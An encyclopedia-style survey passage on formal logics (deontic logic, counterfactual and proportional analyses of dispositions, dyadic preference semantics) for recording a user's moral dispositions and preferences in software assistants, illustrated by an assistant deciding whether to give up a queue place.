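# Formal logics for representing dispositions and moral preferences in software agents

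## What is to be represented, and why in a logic

A software agent is a program that chooses actions on its own, often on behalf of a person. When it acts for someone in a moral matter, it needs a record of that person's moral outlook that it can store and apply. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several formal languages for such records, drawn from different branches of logic and decision theory. Some describe dispositions, the ways a person tends to behave under certain conditions. Others rank actions from better to worse, or state duties and their exceptions.

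### A place in the queue

*Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital assistant that holds its user's place in an electronic queue. A person in a wheelchair has a later place, and the assistant can either swap the two places or do nothing. The stakes are deliberately low. Donati and colleagues are concerned with routine decisions that people may soon hand over to software, such as whether to turn down the thermostat or switch off an ad blocker on an independent newspaper's site.

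A designer could record that the user, Anna, would give up her place to someone in greater need. This is a disposition. Its stimulus, the condition that triggers it, is that someone in greater need is waiting behind her. Its manifestation, the behaviour that shows it, is that she swaps places with them. Such a record is right or wrong in roughly the way a forecast is.

Anna might also think it better to swap and still not do it, because she is tired or finds the offer embarrassing. Her ranking of "swap" above "keep" is a moral preference, and in the ordinary sense of the word she can have that preference while acting against it. Decision theorists often rule this out by defining preference in terms of choice. Donati and colleagues cite, as an analogy for their own method, the behaviourist view that an agent prefers x to y if and only if she chooses x over y whenever she has the opportunity.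 On this view, a person who always keeps her place and always regrets it has no preference for swapping. An assistant that followed this definition would also keep the place, which may not be what she wants it to do.

Now suppose that Anna has promised to collect a child at five and will be late if she moves back. She ought to swap and she ought to keep her promise, but she cannot do both. Strictly speaking, only this version of the case is a moral dilemma, although questionnaire research uses the term for almost any morally loaded choice. The assistant can choose an action if it knows which one Anna would take or which she ranks higher, but that information does not include the overridden duty, which may still matter. If the assistant swaps, for example, somebody should ring the school.

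### What a logic adds to a list of instructions

A programmer could instruct the agent to swap places if a person in a wheelchair is behind the user, and to keep the user's place if the user has an appointment. These instructions work only when exactly one of them applies.

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) sets out what a logic has that a list lacks. A logic has a grammar, which fixes what counts as a formula; a proof theory, which fixes when one formula follows from others; and a semantics, which specifies exactly when each formula is true. It also has theorems about how proof and truth relate, so that people know how far to rely on the proofs.

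The queue example shows how this is useful. O(A) means "A ought to be the case", ¬ means "not", and s means "Anna's place goes to the person in the wheelchair". When both instructions apply, the first yields O(s) and the second O(¬s). Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, contains the axiom O(A) → ¬O(¬A), which means that A and its opposite cannot both be obligatory. The axiom and O(s) together imply ¬O(¬s), which contradicts the second instruction. A theorem prover can find this contradiction before the assistant joins a queue. The designer can then decide whether to drop an instruction or choose a logic that allows real dilemmas.

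Proof can also expose gaps in an ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues imagine two robots in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. They consider four candidate codes. A harsh code obliges the first robot to end life support, and an extended version also obliges the second to delay the drug. A humane code obliges the second robot not to delay the drug, and its extended version also obliges the first to keep the patient alive. For each code, the robots' overseers ask whether the best outcome provably follows if the robots meet their obligations. It follows only from the extended humane code. The shorter humane code fails only because it has no rule about life support, an omission that a person reading a list of decent-sounding instructions might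 well miss.

Bringsjord and colleagues argue for logic largely on grounds of trust. Testing shows that a program behaved well in the cases tried, whereas a proof covers every case the formulas describe. This is an advantage, but it depends on the formulas being right. If the formal description of the queue leaves out the wheelchair, the assistant will do the wrong thing even if the deduction is flawless. The logic itself may also be at fault. Bringsjord and colleagues describe a surgeon who ought to operate but does not, and who has further duties about what to tell the patient in either case. This situation is possible, yet a contradiction follows from it in standard deontic logic.

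### Possible worlds and two kinds of "if"

Most of these logics use possible worlds to give their formulas meaning. A possible world is a complete way things could be. For example, Anna keeps her place in the actual world but swaps in another that is otherwise much like it.

"Necessarily p", written □p, is true when p holds in every world that is possible relative to this one. For instance, it is necessary that if Anna swaps places with someone, that person swaps places with her. Obligation, written O(p), has a similar structure. *Deontic logic* (Føllesdal and Hilpinen, 1971) describes the standard account, on which O(p) is true when p holds in all the ideal alternatives to the actual world. If Anna ought to swap places, then she does so in all of these ideal worlds.

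The analogy is imperfect because necessity implies truth and obligation does not. If it is necessary that p, then p, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* notes, but people leave duties undone, and the actual world need not be among the ideal ones. The standard account also sorts worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable ones, without ranking them further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*. A designer who wants to record that it is worse for a child to wait at the school gate than for a stranger to wait in a queue needs an ordering as well.

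Conditionals need more care, because a disposition is a matter of what someone does *if* something happens. The simplest "if" in logic is the material conditional, p → q, which is false only when p is true and q is false. On a day when nobody in a wheelchair is behind Anna, the material conditional "if a person in a wheelchair is behind Anna today, Anna swaps" is therefore true, but so is "if a person in a wheelchair is behind Anna today, Anna keeps her place". If dispositions were represented this way, everyone would count as generous until they were first tested.

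A counterfactual conditional concerns what would happen, as in "if a person in a wheelchair were behind Anna, she would swap". On the usual account, from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, this sentence is true if Anna swaps in the worlds most like the actual one in which there is such a person. It can be false even if the occasion never comes. Donati and colleagues explain courage with a counterfactual: if the courageous person were in a dangerous situation, she would face the challenge. A coward who has never met danger satisfies this conditional if it is read as material, but not if it is read as counterfactual.

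New information also affects the two conditionals differently. If p → q is true, then (p and r) → q is true for any r, but a true counterfactual may become false when a condition is added. Anna would swap if a person in a wheelchair were behind her, but perhaps not if she were also about to miss her train. Donati and colleagues tell readers not to take the arrow in their notation for material implication, since one more fact about the situation, or one more available action, may reverse a person's choice. Early deontic logic also had trouble with conditionals. Føllesdal and Hilpinen trace a serious flaw in its first axiom systems to a confusion of material with strict implication (a material conditional that holds necessarily), which made "ought" and "is" logically equivalent.

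### Hard ethics and soft ethics

The recent work on personal records tries to capture only part of a person's morality. It relies on the distinction between hard and soft ethics in Floridi's *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018). Hard ethics is reasoning about right and wrong that helps to make, shape or change the law; one of Floridi's examples is the moral case against apartheid legislation. Soft ethics asks what one ought to do over and above existing regulation, without going against or around it.

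Floridi distinguishes hard from soft ethics by how "ought" relates to "may". In hard ethics, a person can have a duty to do what the law forbids. He calls this the Rosa Parks Principle, after her refusal to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. In soft ethics, "ought implies may". Formalizing this takes two operators, O for moral obligation and L for legal permission. O(A) → L(A) then holds for every A in soft ethics, but not in hard ethics. Standard deontic logic has a formula of the same form, which says that whatever is obligatory is permissible, but there both notions belong to a single body of norms, so Parks's refusal is not a counterexample to it.

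The restriction to soft ethics divides the design work between the assistant and the system that provides a service, which Donati and colleagues expect to take care of hard ethics. A railway's booking site complies with data protection law for everybody, while the passenger's own assistant decides whether to add a contribution towards cutting carbon emissions. A care robot must keep all its patients safe, but it can adapt to a patient if making her take a pill would be an affront to her dignity. Differences between users are also easier to defend where the law leaves the choice open.

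A drawback of this approach is that it depends on the law. Floridi thinks it is a mistake to rely on soft ethics where governments disregard human rights. Donati and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their approach is only as good as the laws around it, and that stricter laws leave fewer decisions to be based on a personal profile.

They also stretch the concept beyond Floridi's soft ethics, which is about what one ought to do. Donati and colleagues add the freedom to act on individual priorities within the law, and *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*, a 2024 research roadmap, states outright that soft ethics defines personal preferences. If Anna selfishly keeps her place, she is expressing her soft ethics in the wider sense, but she may be falling short of it in Floridi's.

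Soft ethics is also hard to separate from the law. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) uses a scenario about stealing fruit from a private park and treats a certain pattern of answers as evidence of a "law defying" disposition. Such a disposition hardly belongs to soft ethics, which is meant to apply after compliance with the law. The 2026 version changes "steal" to "grab" and notes that many communities tolerate the practice. Floridi himself says that hard and soft ethics are often impossible to disentangle in practice.

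### From machine ethics to personal profiles

Deontic logic predates its use in machines. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, date it as an academic field to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act ethically, took shape around a symposium in autumn 2005. The programme, from the artificial intelligence society AAAI (2005), lists a paper on mechanised deontic logic alongside one on a utilitarian robot. Another contribution, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), considered a machine that would use a Kantian consistency test to sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory. The intensive-care robots followed in 2006, and the SophoLab project built software agents on modal logic, the logic of necessity and related notions. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, stated ethical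 principles for machines in a modal logic with quantifiers. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 49 papers describing 48 machines. Some used rules from an ethical theory, some learned from data, and some combined the two.

Donati and colleagues see much of this work as a search for universal principles, whereas a group at L'Aquila in Italy has studied personal ones. Autili, Di Ruscio and colleagues (2019), in *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect and Support Citizen’s Ethics and Privacy*, argued that autonomous systems were making decisions without consulting people and proposed a protective layer of software. The project page of Exosoul, which the University of L'Aquila funds, describes this layer as a personal "exoskeleton" that blocks or adapts digital interactions that conflict with the user's ethics and privacy preferences. Alfieri, Inverardi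 and colleagues (2022), in *Exosoul*, made a first attempt to build ethical profiles, using a survey of 317 young people. A questionnaire with thirteen everyday scenarios followed in 2023. The 2024 paper on dispositions started from that questionnaire, and the 2026 model fully formalizes the paper's ideas. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) gives each disposition in an ethical profile a priority that can change with the context.

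### Describing a morality and prescribing one

With the move from machine ethics to profiles, the formulas went from prescribing moral decisions to describing them. Bringsjord and colleagues build prescriptive models. They don't favor any ethical theory, but once human overseers have selected a code, the robot may perform only actions that it can prove the code permits. Donati and colleagues call their approach descriptivist. They want to observe how people's moral decisions vary with their dispositions and circumstances, without judging those decisions.

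The two kinds of model are wrong under different conditions. If Anna would keep her place, "Anna would swap" is false, but "Anna ought to swap" may still be true.

"Anna would swap" implies nothing about what an assistant ought to do without a further premise, for example that the assistant ought to do whatever Anna would do, within the law. This premise is itself prescriptive, and Anna might reject it, since she may behave worse than she would like and want her software to do better. Donati and colleagues answer part of this worry by insisting that eliciting a preference, that is, obtaining it from a person's answers or choices, is not the same as endorsing or implementing it. They expect hard constraints in the systems to stop unlawful preferences from having any effect. Lawful but ungenerous preferences would still get through, and Donati and colleagues accept this as a burden of empowering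 users, much as people value a free press whatever the newspapers print.

The comparison is hard to reconcile with one of the aims on Exosoul's project page, which suggests that producers could reduce their liability by passing responsibility to users "according to their specified ethics". It is fair to hold Anna responsible for an ethics she specified, but much less fair if a program inferred it from her replies to thirteen short scenarios.

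## The logic of dispositions

The obvious way to formalize a disposition is as a conditional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed the simple conditional analysis, on which x is disposed to M when S if and only if x would M if S were the case. Donati and colleagues write a version of it as D(x) ↔ (S(x) → M(x)), where D(x) means that x has the disposition, S(x) that x is in the triggering situation, and M(x) that x behaves in the characteristic way. The difficulty is how to interpret the conditional →.

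### People who have never faced the test

For courage, S is being in danger and M is facing the danger. Ben has never been in danger, so S(b) is false. If the arrow is a material conditional, he counts as courageous by default, just as Anna would count as generous before her first test. He also counts as disposed to run from danger, and as having every other disposition whose stimulus is danger.

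Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to explain such terms using only observation and ordinary logic, moved the test to the front of the formula: S(x) → (D(x) ↔ M(x)). In his "reduction sentence" for solubility, if x is put into water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The corresponding sentence about Ben is true whether or not he is courageous, because S(b) is false, so an untested Ben no longer counts as both brave and cowardly.

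However, this leaves D undefined for anything untested. The reduction sentence doesn't determine whether a sugar lump that never goes into water is soluble. Carnap accepted this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many other philosophers found it deeply problematic. It is a severe problem for a personal profile, because an assistant needs the profile most in situations its user has never faced.

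Reduction sentences can also hide factual claims. Suppose courage shows both in facing physical danger (S₁ and M₁) and in contradicting a superior who is wrong (S₂ and M₂). Carnap's method gives two sentences, S₁(x) → (D(x) ↔ M₁(x)) and S₂(x) → (D(x) ↔ M₂(x)). Together they imply M₁(x) ↔ M₂(x) for anyone who has been in both situations, so such a person faces the danger if and only if they also speak up. This is a claim about human psychology, and quite possibly a false one, but it follows from what looked like a definition. Philosophers call a disposition with several pairs of stimulus and manifestation "multi-track", and most moral traits seem to be multi-track.

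The counterfactual reading avoids the problem of untested cases. If we write □→ for the counterfactual "if", the analysis becomes D(x) ↔ (S(x) □→ M(x)), and Ben's courage depends on what he would do in danger. Donati and colleagues use the ordinary arrow in their formula but explain it with "would", so the counterfactual reading is fairer to them.

### Finks, masks and mimickers

The philosopher C. B. Martin argued against the counterfactual version with a device he called an electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The electro-fink sits on a dead wire, senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live before contact, so the counterfactual is true of the wire even while it is dead. On its reverse cycle, the device makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact, so the counterfactual is false although the wire is live.

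Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that a reverse-cycle fink, which removes a disposition when its stimulus arrives, need be no stranger than a fast circuit-breaker. He also answers the objection that a disposition still present when the stimulus arrives should seemingly manifest before it disappears. Many dispositions take time to manifest, as charge, tiny cracks or vexation build up, and the process stops if the disposition disappears partway through.

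People's dispositions can be finkish too. Ben might be a coward whom a real fire would make brave enough to run in and fetch a neighbour. The counterfactual is true, but it would be odd to call him brave before there is a fire. In the reverse case, a clerk is corruptible until somebody offers her a bribe, and the offer shocks her into honesty.

Someone who only wants to forecast Ben's behaviour can ignore all this and use the counterfactual, but an assistant cannot always do so, because it encounters the stimulus in its user's place. Anna, the user in the queue example, might become generous only when she sees a person in a wheelchair. If her software handles the queue while she is at home, she never sees him and so never becomes generous.

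A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A well-packed fragile glass would not break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile. Donati and colleagues give the moral example of a kind person who is overwhelmed and unsupported in a stressful job and reacts to others with frustration or detachment. "If a colleague needed help, she would help" is false of her during this period, yet few people would say that she has stopped being kind.

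Anyone can unpack a glass and see that its structure has not changed, but a mask is much harder to tell from a fink in a person. Stress that suppresses kindness (a mask) and stress that removes it for a while (a fink) may produce the same behaviour. A questionnaire filled in during the stressful period may record the person as unkind in either case.

Mimickers produce the behaviour without the disposition. In an example that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it, and the Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if someone struck it, but it is not fragile. Similarly, a stingy employee may give to every office collection because his manager reads the list of donors. He would give if someone asked, but he is not generous.

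Lewis thinks that fragility requires breaking by a certain direct and standard process, but he denies that all dispositions require this. HIV, for example, kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections, and people still call it a lethal virus. Moral traits seem to differ in the same way. Generosity requires roughly the right motive, but a man who is always on time because he fears his boss is still punctual. We cannot tell a generous donor from a mean one from their choices alone, which is a good reason for the L'Aquila questionnaire to ask people to justify their answers.

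Some philosophers keep the simple analysis and deny that the cases are counterexamples. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. Lewis objects to this kind of defence because he takes dispositions to be intrinsic, so that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He imagines a sorcerer who guards one glass from a production line, ready to cast a protective spell if anything hits it. An identical glass without a guard is fragile, so the guarded glass must be fragile too. Lewis also describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother.

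Lewis therefore revises the analysis. On his account, x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause r. He adds that B must supply everything that x contributes to the cause. This handles finks, because the condition concerns what would happen if the wire stayed as it is. Masks remain a problem, since the packed glass keeps its structure and still does not break. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) maintains that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily, and proposes a causal model instead.

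Intrinsic properties are harder to identify in a person than in a glass. A kind woman's workload is external to her, for example, but her exhaustion is not. Lewis allows a thing to have two opposite dispositions at once, so a shy man might be disposed both to help a stranger and to lose his nerve before he does. A profile that includes both dispositions needs some way to choose between them.

### Naming every condition

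Donati and colleagues acknowledge these counterexamples and respond by "getting more specific". They assume that the antecedent explicitly includes all the relevant enabling conditions, meaning everything the stimulus needs to have its effect. The kind woman is then disposed to help when a colleague needs help, she is not overwhelmed and she has support, so her behaviour this month no longer counts against that disposition. Lewis treats poison similarly, as something that kills those who swallow it without its antidote.

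Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that conditional analyses face further problems even if they avoid finks and masks. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, sets out their case against using very precise conditionals, such as that an object would break if it fell from exactly one metre, on Earth, onto a surface of a stated hardness. A sturdy concrete block might have an Achilles' heel. It survives almost anything, but a chain reaction breaks it if it lands on one particular corner at the right angle and with the right force. A precise conditional may describe that fall, yet the block is not fragile. A crystal glass may survive one particular fall and still be fragile, so an object can be fragile without satisfying every precise conditional.

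Donati and colleagues adopt the strategy and cite Manley and Wasserman, who think that it ultimately fails. The Achilles' heel objection matters little if the model only stores what a person would choose in one described situation, because that does not attribute a general trait to her. But Donati and colleagues also say that a person is helpful if and only if she would choose the helpful action in settings that call for help, and they assume that people behave consistently in similar scenarios. The objection matters for these claims. A timid man who happens to be calm around large dogs could give a brave answer to a scenario about a dog, and an assistant that generalized from it would wrongly treat him as brave.

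### Counting cases

Manley and Wasserman replace the single conditional with a proportion. An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where a C-case is a specific way for C to come about. The crystal glass would break in most of its possible falls, and the block in very few. Masks are no longer counterexamples either, because the glass is packed in only some of the cases in which someone strikes it.

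The proposal also accounts for "more courageous than". A counterfactual is either true or false, so under the simple analysis Carla and Dora can both be courageous, but neither can be more courageous than the other. Suppose that Carla would face the danger in 85 out of 100 varied dangerous situations, Dora in 70 and Ben in 20. Under the proposal, Carla is more courageous than Dora, and Dora is more courageous than Ben. Whether Dora is simply "courageous" depends on the threshold used in the conversation, which may be higher among firefighters than among accountants.

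This is one of two ways in which dispositions depend on context. The other is that circumstances such as stress can keep a disposition from showing. Donati and colleagues discuss this at length, emphasizing that a courageous person does not lose her courage when circumstances inhibit it. A change in the standard for courage has nothing to do with her circumstances, and a profile that stored only the word "courageous" would omit the standard used to judge her.

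Vetter accepts the idea of proportions but finds a gap in how Manley and Wasserman apply it. Imagine an object that has a 99 per cent chance of breaking in every kind of fall. On the standard account, a counterfactual is true only if its consequent holds in all of the closest worlds, and for each kind of fall the object survives in a few of those worlds. None of the counterfactuals is true, so the object does not count as fragile, which is absurd. A person who helps 99 times out of 100 in every kind of situation would fail to count as helpful for the same reason. Vetter proposes making each case completely specific, so that it consists of one world, one object and one time. The object then either breaks or does not break in each case, so one can count the cases in which it breaks.

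She also asks what makes a proportion suitable. She suggests, as a rough illustration, that a typical fragile thing might break in at least 70 per cent of the cases in which it falls. But if fragility is a disposition to break in any situation, the figure may be below 1 per cent, because glasses spend most of their time in cupboards. In Manley and Wasserman's own example, a man disposed to become violent in the evening does so on about a third of evenings. If a "suitable" proportion can be anything from almost none to almost all, we learn little from the term about what dispositions have in common.

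Counting cases also raises a mathematical problem. There are infinitely many possible cases, and an infinite set can be the same size as one of its own parts, so counting may not yield a proportion. Sometimes another measure is available. For example, a one-metre stretch of a 100-metre line is shorter than the rest of the line, although both contain infinitely many points. Nobody has a comparable measure for dangerous situations.

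### Dispositions as possibilities

In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter identifies a disposition by its manifestation alone, without a stimulus, and explains it through "can" rather than "would". A fragile vase is one that can easily break, and an irascible person is one who can easily become angry. She notes that words such as "fragile" and "irascible" name only the manifestation, and that dictionaries explain them with "liable to", "capable of" or "easily". Her account suits dispositions with no particular trigger. A loquacious man talks when he is happy, sad, in company or alone, so there is no obvious stimulus to put into a conditional.

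She develops the idea into a formal logic in her book *Potentiality*. A handout on the book from an Oxford project, Metaphysics of Entanglement's *Chapter 5 Formalizing Potentiality*, gives the main definitions. POT is an operator that turns a predicate into another predicate, so POT[φ](t) means that t has a potentiality to be φ. Several principles govern it:

- If being φ logically implies being ψ, a potentiality to be φ implies a potentiality to be ψ. Someone with a potentiality to lie to a friend has a potentiality to lie.
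- A thing has a potentiality to be φ or ψ if and only if it has a potentiality to be φ or a potentiality to be ψ.
- Nothing has a potentiality for a contradiction.
- Whatever is φ has a potentiality to be φ.

Potentialities can also be iterated, since a thing may have a potentiality for something to have a further potentiality. For example, a child who cannot play the piano may be able to acquire the ability.

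These principles resemble those for possibility, and they imply that an assistant learns little from the mere fact that someone has a potentiality. Anna has a potentiality to swap places and a potentiality to keep her place. These are consistent because they do not imply a potentiality to do both at once, and nearly everyone else has them too. By the last principle, anyone who has lied once has a potentiality to lie. People differ in how easily they do these things, so only the degrees of their potentialities are useful to an assistant.

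Vetter also measures degrees by proportions, but over situations of every kind. She argues against ranking possibilities by how close the nearest world is in which they come true. The one fall that breaks the concrete block could happen in an ordinary world, and the block would then rank as more fragile than a champagne glass. To avoid the problem of infinite sets, she proposes counting within a finite selection of cases whose circumstances vary as widely as possible.

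Her example is about irascibility. Ann gets angry whenever anyone shouts at her, even slightly, and never otherwise. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, stare at her, politely ask her to wait or deny her the dessert she wanted. Even if both are angry in about the same share of all cases, Betty is more irascible, because her anger is harder to avoid. A questionnaire also covers only a small selection of situations, so thirteen scenarios about queues would measure something narrower than helpfulness, however carefully people answered them.

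The two ways of counting can disagree about courage. Manley and Wasserman can count only dangerous situations, so that safe ones do not affect how courageous a person is. Vetter has to get the same result through the choice of cases. Neither method determines how to weigh a barking dog against a man with a gun. Unless grave dangers count for more, someone who faces nine small dangers and flees from one grave danger would score higher than someone who does the opposite.

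Donati and colleagues said in 2024, and again in 2026, that moral dispositions come in degrees. But in their 2026 model, a disposition links a situation and a set of available actions to one choice, with no number for how strongly the person is inclined to make it. One could recover a degree by counting the recorded situations in which the person makes the helpful choice, which would reintroduce Manley and Wasserman's proportions.

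Both papers also quote and build on Vetter's summary of the "standard conception" of dispositions, which pairs a stimulus with a manifestation, although Vetter describes it to offer an alternative. The older view is more convenient for software, which must represent when to act as well as what its user is capable of. It also fits dispositions such as sneezing near flowers, which are awkward for Vetter because being disposed to sneeze near flowers is more than a possibility of becoming allergic to them. Vetter replies that "disposed to ... if ..." is largely a philosopher's phrase, and that intuitions about it should carry less weight than intuitions about ordinary words like "fragile".

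### What usually happens

Donati and colleagues mention fuzzy logic, developed by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, as a possible tool for finer-grained dispositions. Zadeh used the word "disposition" in another sense, to mean a statement that is usually but not always true, such as "birds can fly". Such a statement contains an implicit quantifier, "most" or "usually", which fuzzy logic treats as a proportion without sharp boundaries.

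Suppose that "most" applies fully to proportions of 80 per cent and above, not at all to 60 per cent and below, and to a growing degree in between. Anna is in no hurry in most of her queues, and in most of those she lets someone in greater need go first. Multiplying the two quantifiers shows that she is unhurried and gives way in "most of most" of her queues. "Most of most" applies fully from 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent and not at all at or below 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent, so the conclusion could be true to some degree even if such queues make up fewer than half. With a third "most", the threshold for applying fully falls to about 51 per cent.

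The chain works only because the second statement is about the same queues as the first. Suppose that Anna has been in 100 unhurried queues and gave way in 90 of them. She has been in ten queues at the railway station, and nine of those were unhurried. She is usually unhurried at the station, and she usually gives way when unhurried, but those nine queues may all be among the ten where she did not give way, so she may never have given way at the station.

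Zadeh's statements describe patterns across cases, whereas the philosophers' dispositions belong to a thing or a person. If only actual cases count, "usually" is no help with someone like Ben, who has no record of facing danger.

### Whether the list of conditions can be complete

In the 2026 model, a finite list of features describes each situation, for example whether it is dangerous or chaotic and whether anyone controls access. Each feature is true, false or left open. Twenty features give 1,048,576 descriptions if each must be true or false, and about 3.5 billion if any may be left open. No questionnaire can cover them all, although most combinations will make no difference to what people do.

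A more basic problem is that a designer could never know whether such a list included everything that would make a difference. Anna might keep her place if the man in the wheelchair had just insulted the clerk, if he were her former husband, or if the fire alarm were ringing. The designer can add each of these exceptions only once somebody has thought of it.

One response is to add a catch-all, such as "other things being equal" or "if nothing interferes". Several philosophers object that this makes the analysis empty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because the conditional then means that the glass would break if struck, unless it didn't. Others think the risk is harmless or try to spell out the clause without making it empty. The same worry applies to Donati and colleagues, who presume that when a helpful person acts selfishly, something has prevented her disposition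 from showing. That is often true, but unless there is a limit on what counts as interference, no amount of selfish behaviour could show that the record of her as helpful was wrong.

Another response is to hold everything about the person fixed and change only the stimulus. Lewis shows that this fails for glass, because a struck glass whose intrinsic character did not change would not bend, compress or vibrate, and so would not break. Similarly, Anna could not notice the man in the wheelchair if her state of mind had to stay exactly as it was before she noticed him. Someone has to choose which facts to hold fixed, and that choice already draws on knowledge of how people work.

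Vetter's completely specific cases leave nothing out only because each contains an entire world and its history. She concedes that conditionals about such cases look far too complicated to guide action, and suggests that people rely on rougher ones that are mostly right. An assistant has to do the same. In a narrow service, the assistant may receive only a few facts, and a finite list can include them all, but it still cannot include everything that would have mattered to Anna had she been there.

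In Donati and colleagues' notation, adding one fact can reverse a recorded choice, which could not happen if the record included every enabling condition. The assumption that the record is complete is therefore best treated as an idealization, and the recorded conditionals as open to being overturned by new information.

Material conditionals cannot represent dispositions that have exceptions. If "if a colleague asks, she helps" and "if a colleague asks and she is overwhelmed, she does not help" are material conditionals, together they imply that no colleague ever asks her while she is overwhelmed. As counterfactuals, they can both be true even if colleagues often ask her while she is overwhelmed, provided that the first is about ordinary days. It can also be true that if a colleague asks, she is overwhelmed and the colleague's child is ill, she helps. Lewis calls this feature of counterfactuals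 "variable strictness". *Potentiality Chapter 2*, a Metaphysics of Entanglement handout on Vetter's second chapter, links masks to the same behaviour, which it calls non-monotonicity: a conclusion that follows from some facts may no longer follow when more are added.

A designer can get the same effect in classical logic by writing the exception into the rule, as in "she helps if a colleague asks and she is not overwhelmed." But this rule yields no conclusion when the assistant does not know whether she is overwhelmed. A default rule lets the assistant assume she is not, conclude that she will help, and withdraw that conclusion if it learns otherwise.

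## Moral preferences as orderings and as choices

A disposition concerns what a person would do, while a moral preference, in the ordinary sense, concerns what she thinks is better. Logicians usually record such preferences by ranking possible worlds from better to worse. Economists more often record which action the person picks from each set of available actions, called a menu. When her choices are consistent enough, the two records contain the same information.

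### The best worlds that remain

If worlds are only ideal or not ideal, it is hard to say what anyone ought to do once something has gone wrong. Lewis (2000), in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*, gives the example that you ought not to be robbed, but given that you have been, you ought to be helped. No ideal world contains the robbery, so none contains help after it. We need to rank the non-ideal worlds, so that robbery followed by help is better than robbery without help.

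Conditional obligation, written O(A/B), means that A ought to be the case given B. In the semantics that Sven Danielsson and Bengt Hansson proposed in the late 1960s, O(A/B) is true if and only if A holds in all the best worlds where B is true. An unconditional obligation, O(A), requires A to hold in all the best worlds overall. Spohn's *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic* (1975) gives a complete set of axioms for Hansson's version and proves it decidable, so a mechanical procedure can settle whether any formula is a theorem. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (2023) implements a related system in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which allows computers to check proofs in that system.

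The standard test for these logics is an example Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go.

Let h mean that he goes and t that he tells them. In standard deontic logic, O(h) and O(h → t) together imply O(t), but ¬h and ¬h → O(¬t) imply O(¬t), so he has two incompatible duties. The other ways of writing the two conditionals each make one of the four sentences follow from another, though none does in English. Bringsjord and colleagues' example of a surgeon who ought to operate but does not leads to the same problem.

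*Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent, 2021) removes the contradiction by ordering four worlds. The best is the one in which the man goes and tells his neighbours, and the worst is the one in which he tells them but stays at home. The worlds in which he goes unannounced, or stays at home and says nothing, are in between. O(h) is true because he goes in the best world. O(t/h) is true because he tells them in the best world in which he goes, and O(¬t/¬h) is true because he says nothing in the best world in which he stays at home. All three formulas remain true when he does not go.

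This works only because two tempting inferences are invalid. First, we cannot infer O(¬t) from O(¬t/¬h) and the fact that the man stays at home, because he does tell his neighbours in the best world overall. An assistant therefore has to put the settled facts into the condition before it works out what ought to be done, and somebody must decide which facts are settled. If the man is still at home but could leave in time, telling him not to phone on the grounds that he is not going is poor advice. Second, we cannot add conditions freely, since O(t) is true but O(t/¬h) is false. This is useful because it leaves room for duties with exceptions.

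### When "best" is unclear

A person may be unable to compare two options. Suppose Anna can either visit her mother or help a friend move house, and she neither prefers one nor ranks them as equal. Parent distinguishes optimal worlds, which are at least as good as every alternative, from maximal worlds, for which there is no better alternative. Anna has two maximal worlds and no optimal one. If "best" means maximal, she may do either. If it means optimal, there are no best worlds, so "all the best worlds are A-worlds" is true for every A, and she is obliged to do everything, including the impossible. A designer who expects people to have gaps in their rankings should therefore choose the maximal reading, or follow Lewis, who counts an obligation as false when there is nothing to base it on.

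There may also be no best world because the worlds get better without end. Suppose that for every sum a rich man could give away, a larger one would be better. Lewis covers such cases by making O(A/B) true if some B-world with A ranks above every B-world without A. For each sum, the man then ought to give more than that sum, although he cannot give more than every sum. The problem does not arise for an agent that describes situations with a finite list of true-or-false features, because it can distinguish only finitely many worlds.

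A more serious difficulty for soft ethics is that the definition is demanding. If Anna swaps places in all the best worlds, she ought to swap and may not keep her place. Yet many people would say that swapping is kind but optional. Sven Ove Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, starts instead from the principle that whatever is better than something permitted is itself permitted. This allows Anna either to keep her place or to swap, even though swapping is better. If she thinks of swapping as a kindness, a profile that stored her ranking of "swap" above "keep" as a duty would misrepresent her view.

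### Orderings from ranked reasons

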